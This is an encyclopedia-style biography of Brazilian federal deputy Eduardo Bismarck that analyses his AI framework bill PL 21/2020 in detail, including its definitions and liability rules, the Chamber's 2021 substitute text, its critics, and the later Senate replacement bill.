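# Eduardo Bismarck, Brazilian federal deputy and author of the AI bill PL 21/2020

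## Education, election and work in the Chamber of Deputies

Eduardo Henrique Maia Bismarck (born 14 November 1981) is a Brazilian lawyer and politician who first took his seat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, in February 2019. He represents Ceará, a state in the north-east. In February 2020 he introduced PL 21/2020 (*projeto de lei*, or bill), the first bill for a general legal framework on artificial intelligence to pass the Chamber. In 2026 he left the Democratic Labour Party (PDT) for the Green Party (PV), and on 4 October he lost his bid for re-election. As of December 2026 he is serving his second term, which ends on 31 January 2027.

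### Law, family and party

Bismarck comes from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, and is listed as a lawyer in OpenSanctions, a database that covers people in public office. His father, Bismarck Maia, is a politician based in Aracati, a coastal municipality east of Fortaleza. According to OpenSanctions, Maia has served as mayor of Aracati and as a federal deputy. He was still mayor in May 2024, according to the local outlet Sinal News. Federal deputies run statewide, but many draw a large part of their vote from a few municipalities where local leaders back them, so his father's following in Aracati is an electoral asset for Bismarck. In March 2025 Maia proposed his son as a candidate for governor of Ceará.

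Accounts of when Bismarck joined the PDT differ by a year, and 2017 is the better date. The OECD's *Eduardo Bismarck*, an undated profile whose text he supplied, describes him as a member of the Chamber for the PDT "since 2018", but that is when he won his seat, not when he joined the party. Electoral law requires candidates to have belonged to their party for six months by election day, so he had to be a member by early April 2018.

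### The elections of 2018 and 2022

Ceará fills 22 of the Chamber's 513 seats. A state's share depends on its population (Diário do Nordeste, *Câmara dos Deputados*, 2026). The whole state is one constituency with an open list. Voters pick one candidate or just a party, and the candidates' individual votes decide their order within the party.

Diário do Nordeste's *Quantos votos são necessários para eleger um deputado federal ou estadual* (2026) explains how seats are allocated first to parties and then to their candidates. Officials divide all valid votes in the state by 22 to get the electoral quotient. They then divide each party's total votes, including those for its candidates and for the party label, by that quotient. The result, rounded down, is the number of seats the party wins at this stage. These go to its candidates with the most votes, provided each has at least a tenth of the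 quotient, and a further calculation distributes the remaining seats. For example, if the quotient is 100,000, a party with 320,000 votes wins three seats at this stage, and a candidate needs at least 10,000 votes of his own to take one.

Candidates can win seats with fewer votes than others who lose, which can look odd to anyone used to single-member districts. In October 2026 André Fernandes of the Liberal Party received 684,372 votes, the most any federal deputy has ever had in Ceará. Two of his party colleagues won seats with 64,870 and 56,068 votes, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Veja lista de deputados federais eleitos no Ceará em 2026* (2026). Three other candidates received more than 100,000 votes but did not win seats, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Três candidatos do Ceará superam 100 mil votos e ficam fora* (2026). For a candidate without a very large personal vote, the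 choice of party can matter as much as the campaign.

Bismarck won his first seat in October 2018, when more than 47% of the deputies elected were first-timers, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. Four years later he was one of 18 sitting deputies from Ceará who ran again. He won a second term, according to Diário do Nordeste's *De Mauro Filho a Priscila Costa, veja quem são os deputados federais* (2026), which also lists him among the six who lost in 2026.

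When Bismarck won in 2018, parties could still pool their votes in a coalition that lasted only for the election. When he won again in 2022, they could do so only through a party federation, whose members must act as a single party in Congress as well as in elections.

### How a bill moves

The Chamber's president sends a deputy's bill to the committees that deal with its subject. Each committee's chair names a member as rapporteur, who studies the bill and recommends approving or rejecting it. The rapporteur may also propose a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full rewrite that members vote on instead of the original. A bill can pass under its author's name with very little of the original wording left.

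Committees make the Chamber's final decision on many bills, which go to a vote of the full house only if enough deputies appeal. In 2021, committees with that power decided 203 bills, approving 114 and rejecting 89, while the full Chamber approved 122, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Matérias apreciadas pelo Plenário* (2021).

Committee review can be slow, though. PL 2533/2022, an education bill by another deputy, had to go through the Education Committee and then the Committee on Constitution, Justice and Citizenship, which would check only whether it was constitutional and legally sound. The first rapporteur recommended approval with a substitute text in June 2023, but two years later the bill was still in the Education Committee, where a second rapporteur, Duda Ramos, was filing a new report (Ramos, 2025). Deputies can vote for the urgency procedure, which takes a bill to the full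 Chamber before the committees have finished. A rapporteur then gives an opinion on the floor and can offer a new text.

After the Chamber passes a deputy's bill, the Senate may pass it, change it, reject it or never vote on it, since senators have no general deadline for voting on it. If the Senate changes the bill, the Chamber decides whether to accept the changes. The president of the Republic can then veto all or part of the text, and Congress can override the veto. Brazil's legal framework for startups went through most of these stages. The Chamber voted on the Senate's amendments in May 2021, and the president signed the law with a partial veto. The Senate rejected an emergency employment measure that the Chamber had passed in August 2021.

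### Committees, board and caucus

Bismarck's OECD profile lists his committee as Constitution, Justice and Citizenship. It is a useful place for a lawyer because it reviews bills on almost any subject and can stop those it finds unconstitutional, even when another committee has approved the policy. He also worked in the Tourism Committee, where he was a rapporteur in 2023.

The same profile lists him on "the Board of the Chamber" without giving his rank. The official record for 2021 lists Bismarck as first alternate, under the presidency of Arthur Lira. The board (*Mesa Diretora*) directs the Chamber's sessions and administration. It has a president, two vice-presidents, four secretaries and four alternates, who stand in for absent secretaries. The post gave Bismarck, then in his first term, regular contact with the people who ran the Chamber, but not control of the agenda, which the president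 sets in consultation with party leaders. That year the Chamber held 163 of its 165 plenary sessions through a remote voting system it had set up for the pandemic.

His next post, coordinator of the Ceará caucus, probably had more practical influence. He held it from 2023 until mid-2024, according to Sinal News. The caucus consists of the state's 22 deputies and three senators, who decide jointly on certain amendments to the federal budget. Since a constitutional change in 2019, the government has had to carry out these amendments, up to a limit. The 25 members come from rival parties and must agree on which hospitals, roads or universities in the state to fund first. The coordinator calls the meetings and seeks agreement, but has only one vote.

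DIAP (2022), a survey by a union-backed institute that monitors Congress, counted caucus coordinators among 162 influential posts there because their holders help to schedule, negotiate and decide on demands from society. Sinal News credited Bismarck with an agreement across the whole caucus. That praise appeared in an article announcing that Fortaleza's city council would give him its highest honour, the Boticário Ferreira Medal, so it warrants the same caution as any tribute. The DIAP survey is better evidence of the job's importance, though it predates his time as coordinator and does not measure how well he performed.

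### Tourism, court experts and private education

Bismarck named education, technology and tourism as his priorities in the OECD profile. His tourism bill, PL 2886/2022, created a National Tour Guide Day. It reached the Senate's Education and Culture Committee in February 2024, and the committee approved it on 13 August, with Senator Rogério Carvalho standing in as rapporteur. In the Senate, the bill needed only the committee's approval, not a vote of all the senators. It became law on 16 September 2024, according to the Senado Federal's file, *Projeto de Lei n° 2886, de 2022*. It probably helped that a day of recognition costs very little and attracts little opposition.

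The tourism voucher was a more substantial proposal, for which Bismarck was the rapporteur, not the author. PL 4537/21 would create a programme called *Conhecendo o Brasil* ("Getting to know Brazil") to encourage domestic travel. Workers could have part of their pay set aside for holidays, and their employers would add 25% of that amount. Participation would be voluntary for both, but those who joined could not withdraw for 12 months. Bismarck recommended approval and the Tourism Committee agreed, as Câmara dos Deputados (2023) reported on 4 May of that year, but the bill still had to pass further stages.

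He also used the Chamber to promote events at home. At his request, it held a public hearing to mark 25 years of Natal de Luz, a Christmas festival organised by Fortaleza's shopkeepers' association. The association's president thanked him from the floor as a "young leader", according to the Chamber's transcript. Such hearings do not change the law, but they give a deputy something to show local business groups.

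PL 1436/2022 is closer to his profession. It would amend the Code of Civil Procedure to set out how courts pay for examinations by doctors and social workers. Judges rely on these experts when, for example, a claimant says he is too ill to work, and experts who don't know when they will be paid have reason to decline further cases. The bill would cover labour, state and federal courts, including the small-claims courts. It moved slowly, and appears in Câmara dos Deputados' *Propostas aguardando parecer do relator*, a list of bills awaiting a rapporteur's report, under the name of André Figueiredo, a fellow PDT deputy from Ceará, with the date 26 September 2023.

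His most visible role in education was outside the committees, as president of a parliamentary front for private education launched in May 2023. A parliamentary front is a registered cross-party group that promotes a subject and has no power to make law. The front took up the federal student-loan scheme FIES and the scholarship programme Prouni, and its goals for 2024 included the legislation to put Brazil's tax reform into effect, according to Sinal News. The outlet's description of the front states that private institutions teach 77% of students in higher education and 20% of pupils in basic education, and that 90% of their students come from the lower and middle income classes. These figures support the case that access to private colleges is a social question, which also helps the colleges' owners, who had a direct interest in how the reform would tax them.

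Bismarck chaired a second parliamentary front, on artificial intelligence. He had introduced PL 21/2020, his bill on the subject, a year into his first term.

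## The AI bill he introduced in February 2020

Bismarck filed PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The bill had 16 short articles and would have applied to public bodies, companies and individuals, whatever they used AI for. Two other AI bills were already before the Senate, and Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves (2020) analysed all three in *Inteligência artificial*.

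### Why he took up AI

In the written justification attached to the bill, Bismarck wrote that AI "is transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work", and he treated its spread as inevitable. He also cited the AI principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019 and that 42 countries, including Brazil, had signed. The labour judge Oscar Krost reports both points in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial*, an article-by-article commentary from about October 2020.

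He called his approach human-centred, but his main aim was to get AI adopted. *A regulação da inteligência artificial e novos contornos para caracterização da responsabilidade* (Nascimento, Souza and Oliveira, 2021) quotes a passage in which he says he expects AI to promote research and innovation, raise productivity, improve well-being and help with global challenges. He also wrote that the bill's principles, rights and duties would be binding, according to *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Leme and colleagues, 16 August 2021), the first technical note on the bill from Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution.

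Much of this reasoning comes from the OECD. The preamble to its 2019 recommendation has the same phrase about societies, economic sectors and the world of work, and nearly the same list of benefits. So the justification explains why Brazil might want an AI law better than it explains why Bismarck wanted to write one. He is the only initiator named in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), but there is no public record of who drafted the text or what prompted it. Technology was one of his declared priorities, Brazil was seeking to join the OECD, and the federal government had opened a consultation on a national AI strategy in December 2019. These facts help explain the timing but don't establish his motive.

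### Definitions, principles and rights

*Relatório sobre Inteligência Artificial e o Projeto de Lei 21/20* (2022), from CEST, a research centre at the University of São Paulo, reproduces the full text of the bill as filed. Article 2 defines an AI system as one based on a computational process that, to pursue goals set by people, can make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The definition does not mention machine learning or any other technique. It plainly covers a bank's credit-scoring model, and arguably a simple program that applies fixed rules.

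Article 6 has six principles:

- a beneficial purpose
- human-centredness
- non-discrimination
- transparency and explainability
- security
- accountability

Article 4 listed innovation, free enterprise and competition alongside human rights, labour rights and privacy, without ranking them. Article 3 showed the bill's priorities more clearly, because it required anyone interpreting the law to consider AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness and growth, as well as for human and social development. A company could have cited that article in its favour in a close case.

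The bill gave rights to "interested parties", meaning everyone involved in or affected by an AI system, directly or indirectly. They could find out which institution was responsible for the system and how it used their sensitive data. They could also obtain clear information about the criteria and procedures that affected them adversely, subject to trade secret protection. They could make these requests at any time and go to court individually or as a group.

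Under the bill, if a bank's software turned down a loan application, the applicant could ask the bank what criteria the software used, though the bank could withhold trade secrets. The bill preserved article 20 of Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which lets people request a review, not necessarily by a human, of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. It added no new right to have such decisions reconsidered.

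### AI agents and their duties

The bill uses "AI agent" to mean a person, company, public body or other entity that takes part in a system's life cycle, not a piece of software. Development agents plan and design the system, collect and process data, build the model, test it or deploy it. Operation agents monitor and run it. In the loan example, the firm that built the model is a development agent and the bank is an operation agent. A bank that built its own model would be both.

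Article 9 lists the same duties for both kinds of agent, with one exception. They had to:

- disclose which institution was responsible for the system
- provide information about its criteria and procedures
- comply with the data protection law
- assess the system's objectives, benefits and risks before deploying it
- answer, as the law provides, for its decisions
- protect it continuously against cyberattacks

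The exception applied to the agent responsible for establishing the system, who also had to shut it down if human control was no longer possible. The bill did not specify how to determine that control had been lost.

### The impact report and government

The AI impact report was the bill's main tool for oversight. It would describe a system's life cycle and the steps that agents had taken to manage risks at each stage, including risks to security and privacy. Article 13 only allowed the federal government, states and municipalities to request publication when they could justify the need, and it set no deadline and no consequence for refusing. This is weaker than the obligation to produce a report that Nascimento and colleagues read into the definition. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, so a company could have faced many requests, each based on a different idea of justified need.

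Most of the other articles about government were meant to promote AI. Public authorities were to encourage investment, adapt laws to new technology, prefer open standards, train workers and teachers, and make it easier for public services to use AI to save money. Public bodies that built or ran AI systems would follow the same rules as private companies.

Article 10 also called for government, business, civil society and academia to take part in governance. Krost objected that workers had no guaranteed seat, although the bill referred repeatedly to labour rights. His objection is persuasive because Bismarck's justification for the bill begins with changes to the world of work. The bill responded to those changes with training, which helps people adapt to decisions about AI but gives them no part in making those decisions.

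### How closely the text follows the OECD

Salomão and colleagues saw a clear debt to the OECD recommendation in the bill's ethical provisions. A comparison of three provisions bears this out.

| Subject | OECD recommendation, 2019 | PL 21/2020 as filed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives and influences real or virtual environments | The same elements in the same order, but without the OECD's remark that systems vary in autonomy |
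| Purpose | Good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities, inclusion of under-represented groups and less economic, social and gender inequality | Good outcomes for people and the planet, greater human capabilities, less social inequality and sustainable development, with no mention of gender or under-represented groups |
| People adversely affected | Able to challenge an outcome, using easily understood information about the factors and logic behind it | Entitled to clear information about criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets, but with no separate right to challenge the outcome |

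The bill's definition is close to a translation of the OECD's, but its provision on people adversely affected is weaker. That provision's wording about criteria, procedures and trade secrets comes almost directly from Brazil's data protection law.

Another likely source for several of the agents' duties is the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, issued in 2018. Like the bill, the guidelines require an assessment before deployment and a shutdown when human control is no longer possible. They also include three protections that PL 21/2020 lacked: a ban on secret profiling, a ban on general-purpose government scoring of citizens, and a right to a final decision by a person.

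Much of the rest came from Brazilian law. Salomão and colleagues noted that the bill's structure resembles that of the data protection law and the *Marco Civil da Internet*, Brazil's 2014 internet law. The wording is also similar, for instance in the guidelines on open standards and shared governance. The bill's Article 13 closely follows a provision that lets the national data protection authority ask public bodies to publish impact reports, but it gives this power to every level of government instead of a specialised authority.

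According to CEST, Emmanuel Goffi, an AI ethicist who spoke at an online meeting about the bill in September 2021, argued that adopting foreign laws without reservation was not always best for Brazil. Salomão and colleagues also warned against importing ethical standards without regard to Brazilian culture, though they saw value in common rules for systems that cross borders. In his justification for the bill, Bismarck treats international agreement as a reason to legislate, which addresses the case for common rules but not the concern about Brazilian culture.

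### Penalties, a regulator and risk classes

None of the 16 articles sets a penalty, creates or designates a regulator, or sorts AI systems into risk classes. The bill mentions risk management several times but applies the same duties to a film recommendation service and a system that helps diagnose cancer. The word "adequate" in the duty to assess risks leaves some room to require more of the diagnostic system, but the bill doesn't specify how much more.

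Salomão and colleagues agreed with Bismarck that the bill was more than a recommendation, since it imposed duties on everyone it covered. But they complained that it did not clearly assign responsibility or punish violations. They contrasted it with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which included fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. Binding duties can have some effect without fines, because a court can order a company to disclose information or pay damages. But under PL 21/2020, the people affected would often have had to discover the problem and bring the case themselves.

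The same researchers wanted strict requirements for high-risk systems and light ones for the rest, as in the European proposal. They suggested basing these requirements on the impact report, with clear rules on what it should contain and when governments could ask for it. Without those rules, they argued, disputes would end up in court, and companies afraid of breaking a vague law might hold back from innovation, which Bismarck wanted above all to promote.

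Salomão and colleagues, though critical of Bismarck, acknowledged that when he filed the bill, no other country had a legislative proposal with detailed rules on AI responsibility and accountability, and they considered his caution justified. This is his best defence, but it excuses the missing risk classes better than the missing regulator, because Brazil's data protection law, from which the bill borrowed extensively, already provided for a national authority and administrative penalties.

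Krost had raised a related problem in 2020. He accepted that a legislator might leave out details to keep a law from becoming outdated, but thought more specific rules should follow. Otherwise, he warned, the abstract principles could amount to no more than a recommendation. Eugenio Garcia, a diplomat who spoke at the September 2021 meeting, thought the bill's principles were so open that it established governance more than regulation, but he liked its balance of rights and obligations.

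### What counts as AI, and what counts as an explanation

FGV's researchers also objected to the bill's use of the term "artificial intelligence". They argued that AI is a field of knowledge, so a law on its use is like a law on the use of trigonometry. In their view, the law should regulate tools that make decisions autonomously, whatever mathematics they rely on, and they proposed limiting article 1 to the development and use of such tools.

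That would have made the law's purpose clearer, but it could have excluded a credit score that a loan officer is free to ignore. Their replacement definition of an AI system also relied on the phrase "artificial intelligence algorithms", which doesn't settle what counts as AI. They called the bill's reference to human-defined objectives too vague, yet the European proposal they cited as a model used the same idea. Unlike the Brazilian bill, the European proposal had an annex listing the techniques it covered.

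Salomão and colleagues also raised harder questions about transparency. They pointed out that some models are too opaque to explain completely, and that some explanation methods produce equations only specialists can follow. The bill promised "clear and adequate" information to anyone adversely affected, but it was unclear whether developers would then have to abandon methods meant for specialists. The researchers asked for the bill to distinguish between interpretability, or how far a person can make sense of a model, and explainability, or active steps to clarify how it works. Bismarck's human-centred approach suggests that explanations should be for the ordinary person, but a court could not easily apply that test.

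### Who answers for harm

Nascimento and colleagues argue that the distinction between the two kinds of AI agent matters most when a system causes damage. In their reading, a development agent should answer for faults that arise while the system is being built, such as bias in the training data, while an operation agent should answer for harmful behaviour that the system learns in use. But they warn that with deep learning, even the developers may be unable to tell where a fault began, so the division could become an obstacle to compensation.

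If a bank's credit model starts rejecting applicants from one neighbourhood, the developer might blame updates made with the bank's customer data, while the bank might blame the original model. An applicant who has to prove which of them is right will probably need an expert and access to both companies' records.

The filed text left liability to existing law instead of dividing it in this way. It required agents to answer for a system's decisions "as the law provides". Its one sentence on sharing responsibility according to each agent's role refers to the duty of cybersecurity, possibly because of a numbering error. Krost noted that Brazilian law already holds manufacturers liable for defective products, and employers for the risks of their business, without proof of fault. Where those rules applied, the applicant might not have to show where the problem started. The two companies could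 argue afterwards about who should bear the cost.

Krost had a more basic worry about the phrase "take decisions". He argued that deciding is an act of will and that a tool can only support the person who uses it. If the law treated the system as the one deciding, people might try to blame it instead of a person. Article 9 largely meets this concern, since it made the agents answer for the system's decisions. The justification's emphasis on managing risks does less to address it, because preventing harm is a separate matter from determining who is liable for it.

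By August 2021 the bill was under the urgency procedure, which Salomão and colleagues considered incompatible with the debate it needed. They noted that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions in the consultation before its own proposal. They asked for more public hearings and consultations, and for a working group to develop the rules on risk and responsibility.

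## The text the Chamber passed in September 2021 and its critics

On 29 September 2021 the Chamber passed a version of PL 21/2020 rewritten by the rapporteur, Luísa Canziani, then a deputy from Paraná for the Brazilian Labour Party (PTB). Her version had ten articles in place of Bismarck's 16. She kept his aim of encouraging AI and most of his principles, but dropped his list of duties for AI agents and added limits on how the state could regulate the technology.

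### From the urgency vote to the final vote

The Chamber approved the bill on 29 September 2021. Digital Policy Alert mistakenly lists an earlier approval on 6 July. That day deputies voted on a request to put the bill under the urgency procedure, according to the official summary, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021). Two days later, the software companies' association ABES still described the bill as ready for a floor vote.

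ABES was reporting on a public hearing held on 8 July, where technology industry representatives disagreed about regulation. Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, opposed any regulation and argued that the data protection law and the Consumer Defence Code already dealt with many of the same issues. Ítalo Nogueira of Assespro, another industry federation, wanted the law to cover the use of AI but not research or development, and asked for lighter penalties. Bismarck's text had no penalties, so Nogueira may have meant one of the other bills the Chamber was considering alongside it. Loren Spíndola, who represented ABES, wanted changes but saw value in a federal law, partly because state assemblies had begun to propose their own.

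Fábio Cozman, director of the University of São Paulo's AI centre, warned against "excessive ties" that could delay Brazil's progress. Gustavo Rodrigues of the Institute for Reference in Internet and Society (IRIS), a research group, pointed to the gap between companies' ethical promises and discriminatory uses of AI. He asked for a process as broad as the ones that produced Brazil's internet and data protection laws. Canziani, rapporteur for the Science and Technology Committee, promised to widen the debate despite the urgency procedure, and the final vote came less than twelve weeks later.

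On 29 September the Workers' Party (PT) tried first to take the bill off the agenda and then to postpone the discussion by one session. Canziani gave her opinion from the floor, as the urgency procedure allows. Leo de Brito, speaking for the PT, asked for changes to the text but later withdrew the party's delaying motions and supported the bill. Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) records these events.

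The Chamber passed the substitute text by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reported that the Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL) was the only party to oppose it. PSOL had won ten seats in 2018, so a few of the 15 votes probably came from members of other parties.

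Deputies then rejected two amendments. One, from the PT, would have required an impact study, with a public report, before anyone developed a high-risk AI system. Congresso em Foco described the other as a way for users to take part in preventing discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire described it as diversity measures in public administration.

Bismarck spoke for the PDT before the vote. He congratulated Canziani, thanked Leo de Brito for dropping the delaying motions and asked his colleagues to approve the bill. Afterwards he thanked the party leaders, Canziani and a federal judge, Caroline Tauk, according to the Câmara dos Deputados summary. His thanks to Tauk suggest that she had helped with the bill, but not how or at what stage. JURIST's *Brazil lawmakers approve bill regulating artificial intelligence* (2021) also reported that he welcomed the rules. He did not defend particular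 articles in these remarks, but by asking for votes he accepted the loss of several provisions he had proposed.

### What he wrote and what the rapporteur wrote

Câmara dos Deputados (2023) reproduces the final wording, dated 30 September 2021. That wording may include changes negotiated with other deputies, so "Canziani's text" here means the version she presented, which she may not have drafted alone.

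| Subject | Bismarck's bill, February 2020 | Canziani's text, September 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as AI | Systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined goals, whatever the technique | Systems that can also learn to perceive, interpret and interact with their surroundings; automation that only follows preset rules falls outside the law |
| Principles | Six | Eight, including a recommendation to look for unlawful bias and a copyright exception for training data |
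| AI agents | Development and operation agents, with a list of duties | No definition of either and no list of duties, but agents must document their internal management |
| Loss of human control | The agent responsible for establishing the system must shut it down | No equivalent |
| Impact report | Federal, state and municipal governments could request publication | No report; public bodies may ask about safety measures when they find a high risk |
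| Work | Labour rights listed beside innovation and free enterprise | No mention of labour rights, only preparation for a changing job market |

Under the copyright exception, developers could train AI on protected works as long as this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of them.

The larger changes concern liability, transparency and regulation. Bismarck's bill made agents answer for a system's decisions "as the law provides", which left existing rules in place. Under article 6 of Canziani's text, future liability rules should normally require proof of fault. They should also take into account how far each agent took part and whether it made reasonable efforts to meet international standards and good market practice. There are two exceptions. An agent whose system harms a consumer is liable without proof of fault, but only for its own part in the harm. Public bodies and companies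 that provide public services are liable for damage their staff cause, and can then recover the money from anyone who acted negligently or on purpose.

Canziani's version narrowed one transparency right and added another. Bismarck's bill gave anyone adversely affected by an AI system a right to clear information about the criteria and procedures it used. Canziani's version offers only the "general criteria" behind a system, and only where there is a potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights. Both versions let companies withhold trade secrets. Her text added a right to know when one is communicating directly with an AI system such as a chatbot. That right has become more useful since 2021, because chatbots are now much harder to tell from people.

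Neither version created an AI regulator. Canziani left regulation to the bodies already responsible for each sector, such as the Central Bank for banking. Under article 8, these bodies would follow federal executive regulations in monitoring how organisations managed AI risks, setting out rights and duties, and recognising self-regulatory institutions. Article 9 reserved lawmaking on AI for the federal government. This addressed the industry's worry that laws would differ from state to state, and ended the role Bismarck had given states and municipalities in requesting impact reports.

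Sector bodies would have had limited room to act, though. They could have made specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law, and only after holding a public consultation and analysing the regulation's likely impact. They would also have had to weigh an AI system's concrete risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. To regulate automated lending, for example, the Central Bank would have had to assess whether the software was worse than the loan officers it replaced. That comparison is sensible, but it could take years, and the banks hold most of the data.

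### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a personal loan because it has confused her with someone who has unpaid debts. The bank would have to tell her that she was dealing with AI if she applied through a chatbot, but not if a branch employee passed on the system's decision. She could also learn who operated the system, but she would already know that it was the bank. The bank would not have to name the company that built the model unless that company also operated it.

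She could ask for the general criteria, such as income and repayment history, if the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights. The bill did not define "relevant", so the bank could dispute that the risk was relevant. Even a full answer might not reveal the mistaken identity, because general criteria describe how the system treats applicants as a group. The bill would not entitle her to a review, an impact report or the reason she was refused.

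Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law would give her a review and clear information about the criteria and procedures if the decision was based solely on automated processing. IRIS (2022), in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, called the bill a step backwards from that standard. But Canziani's text did not repeal article 20, and it listed harmony with the data protection law among its foundations, so the applicant could probably have used both laws. The word "solely" is a harder problem, because the bank might argue that an employee had approved the refusal.

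The rules on compensation depend on who is asking for the loan. The Consumer Defence Code expressly covers banking and credit services, so a personal loan would normally fall under the consumer exception, and she would not have to prove that the bank had been careless. She would still have to show:

- that the refusal resulted from an error, since a bank may lawfully turn down a risky applicant
- that it caused her a loss, for example by making her take a more expensive loan elsewhere
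- that the bank had a part in causing it

The existing consumer code lets a judge reverse the burden of proof for consumers, which would help her where only the bank holds the records. But the bank could cite the bill's limit on liability and blame the company that built the model. She might have to pursue both companies, or argue that the consumer code makes them jointly liable. The bill cited that code but did not specify how the code's rules on joint liability fitted with the new limit.

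A shop owner borrowing to buy stock might not count as a consumer. Under rules that followed article 6, he would then have to prove fault, perhaps by showing that the bank had never tested how the system matched names. The bank could reply that it had followed good market practice. But article 6 only guided future rules, so until those rules were made, his claim would depend on existing law.

If the bank used a fixed formula that did not learn, neither applicant could rely on the bill. They would still be wrongly refused and suffer the same loss, but they could use only the older laws.

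### What the critics objected to

IRIS and a group at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) set out detailed objections in 2022, in submissions to the commission of jurists that the Senate had appointed to prepare a replacement text. IRIS supported excluding automation that cannot learn from the definition of AI, but the PUCRS group considered the exclusion too broad. Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022), in *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*, pointed out that it would leave out the chess computer Deep Blue and many autonomous weapons. The PUCRS group has the better argument, because Article 2 names systems based on logic or knowledge as examples of AI but would exclude the many that never learn.

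Both groups found the duties on bias too weak. Article 5 recommends that agents look for and reduce bias that breaks existing law, and its non-discrimination principle is only to reduce the possibility of discriminatory use. IRIS argued that this conflicted with the constitution and the Inter-American Convention against Racism, and left people without a remedy. Sarlet and colleagues wanted a binding duty because developers already had tools to reduce such risks. Existing bans on discrimination would still have applied, but a binding duty to check for bias could have exposed problems before they harmed anyone.

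The PUCRS group also objected to how broadly the text protected trade secrets. They proposed that outside auditors examine systems that pose a relevant risk, under confidentiality agreements. This addresses the conflict in the loan example well, because an auditor could look for errors without publishing the bank's model. The group also wanted people to be told about security incidents and other failures that put their rights at risk. They took this proposal from LAPIN, a Brazilian internet policy group that had published a note on Canziani's text the day before the vote.

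The bill also encouraged codes of conduct in line with "good global practices", but China, the United States and the European Union govern AI in very different ways. Sarlet and colleagues warned that companies would need large staffs to follow all these practices and decide which ones suited Brazil. They suggested choosing a specific source of guidance, such as the OECD. They also objected that article 5 made safety measures depend partly on economic viability. The bill set no minimum that a company had to meet whatever the cost, although any safety standard involves some judgement about cost.

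IRIS called the liability provisions inconsistent and harmful. Its researchers wanted companies to compensate victims first and divide the cost among themselves later, as Brazilian law already allows in other areas. Otherwise, they argued, the burden of innovation would fall on people who were already vulnerable. Under their proposal, the loan applicant would not have to work out which company had made the mistake.

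IRIS's most serious complaint was that the bill had no penalties and relied heavily on self-regulation, which gave companies little reason to comply. IRIS overstated the problem when it said the bill had no oversight mechanism, since under article 8, sector bodies were to monitor risk management. But the article gave those bodies no new sanctions, so they would have had to use their existing powers. Canziani's text therefore kept a weakness that FGV had criticised in Bismarck's version.

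The bill also did not ban any use of AI. IRIS contrasted this with the European Commission's proposal, which prohibited hidden manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and general social scoring, and tightly restricted live facial recognition by police in public places. One of the cases IRIS cited came from Bismarck's own state, Ceará, where a facial recognition system had included a photo of the American actor Michael B. Jordan as a suspect in a massacre, according to a January 2022 news report.

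Critics also complained about the pace. PSOL's Talíria Petrone told the Chamber that there had been too little discussion and too few public hearings, and Sarlet and colleagues criticized the lack of broad debate. The bill had been in the Chamber for almost 20 months, which is not especially fast, but critics had much less time to study the provisions on fault, sector bodies and limits on new rules, which came from the substitute text.

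### The case for a law of principles

Canziani told the Chamber that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. According to Congresso em Foco, she argued that deputies would discourage investment if they did not pass the bill that day. She did not estimate how much investment was at stake. Her claim about the European Union is only partly right, because the European proposal used risk to decide which duties a company had, whereas her text used it mainly to decide how far the authorities could intervene.

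She also described technology as constantly evolving, The Rio Times reported. This was the supporters' better argument. In a manifesto issued before the vote, ABES (2021) urged deputies to limit the first AI law to principles, so that later regulations or laws could add what further debate showed was needed. Detailed rules written in 2021 would have missed much of what followed, including the spread of general-purpose chatbots from late 2022.

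But the argument works only if regulators can add those rules when they need them, and article 6 made that harder by allowing specific rules only as a last resort. In his warning at the July hearing, Cozman noted that the European Union expected to spend another two or three years discussing its proposal. That is as much a reason to take longer over a law as to put less in it, so his warning does not settle the matter in the supporters' favour.

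## The Senate's replacement bill, his state office and his 2026 defeat

The Senate never voted on the merits of the text the Chamber had passed in September 2021. It had a group of jurists write a new one, PL 2338/2023, which provides for a regulator and fines. The Senate passed that bill on 10 December 2024, and Bismarck's own bill ended the same day. He then ran Ceará's tourism department while a Chamber committee worked on the Senate's bill. He lost his seat in October 2026, before deputies had voted on it.

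### The parliamentary front on AI

On 24 November 2021, eight weeks after the Chamber's vote, deputies and senators launched the Mixed Parliamentary Front for Artificial Intelligence, with Bismarck as its president. ABES (2021) reported that members planned to follow updates to the AI framework and support bills on AI in areas such as health, education and security. Marcos Pontes, then minister of science and technology, attended the launch and called for trained young people, a better budget and infrastructure.

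Bismarck wanted the front to unite Congress behind laws that would help the country develop, and to bring the government, the courts and civil society into the discussion. "May the machine serve the human being," he said. Andriei Gutierrez of ABES spoke for the private sector. No speaker from civil society appears in ABES's account, but ABES is an industry association and may have reported only on its own people.

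A parliamentary front's registration lapses at the end of each four-year legislature, in this case January 2023. It is unclear whether Bismarck renewed it or how much the front did after its launch.

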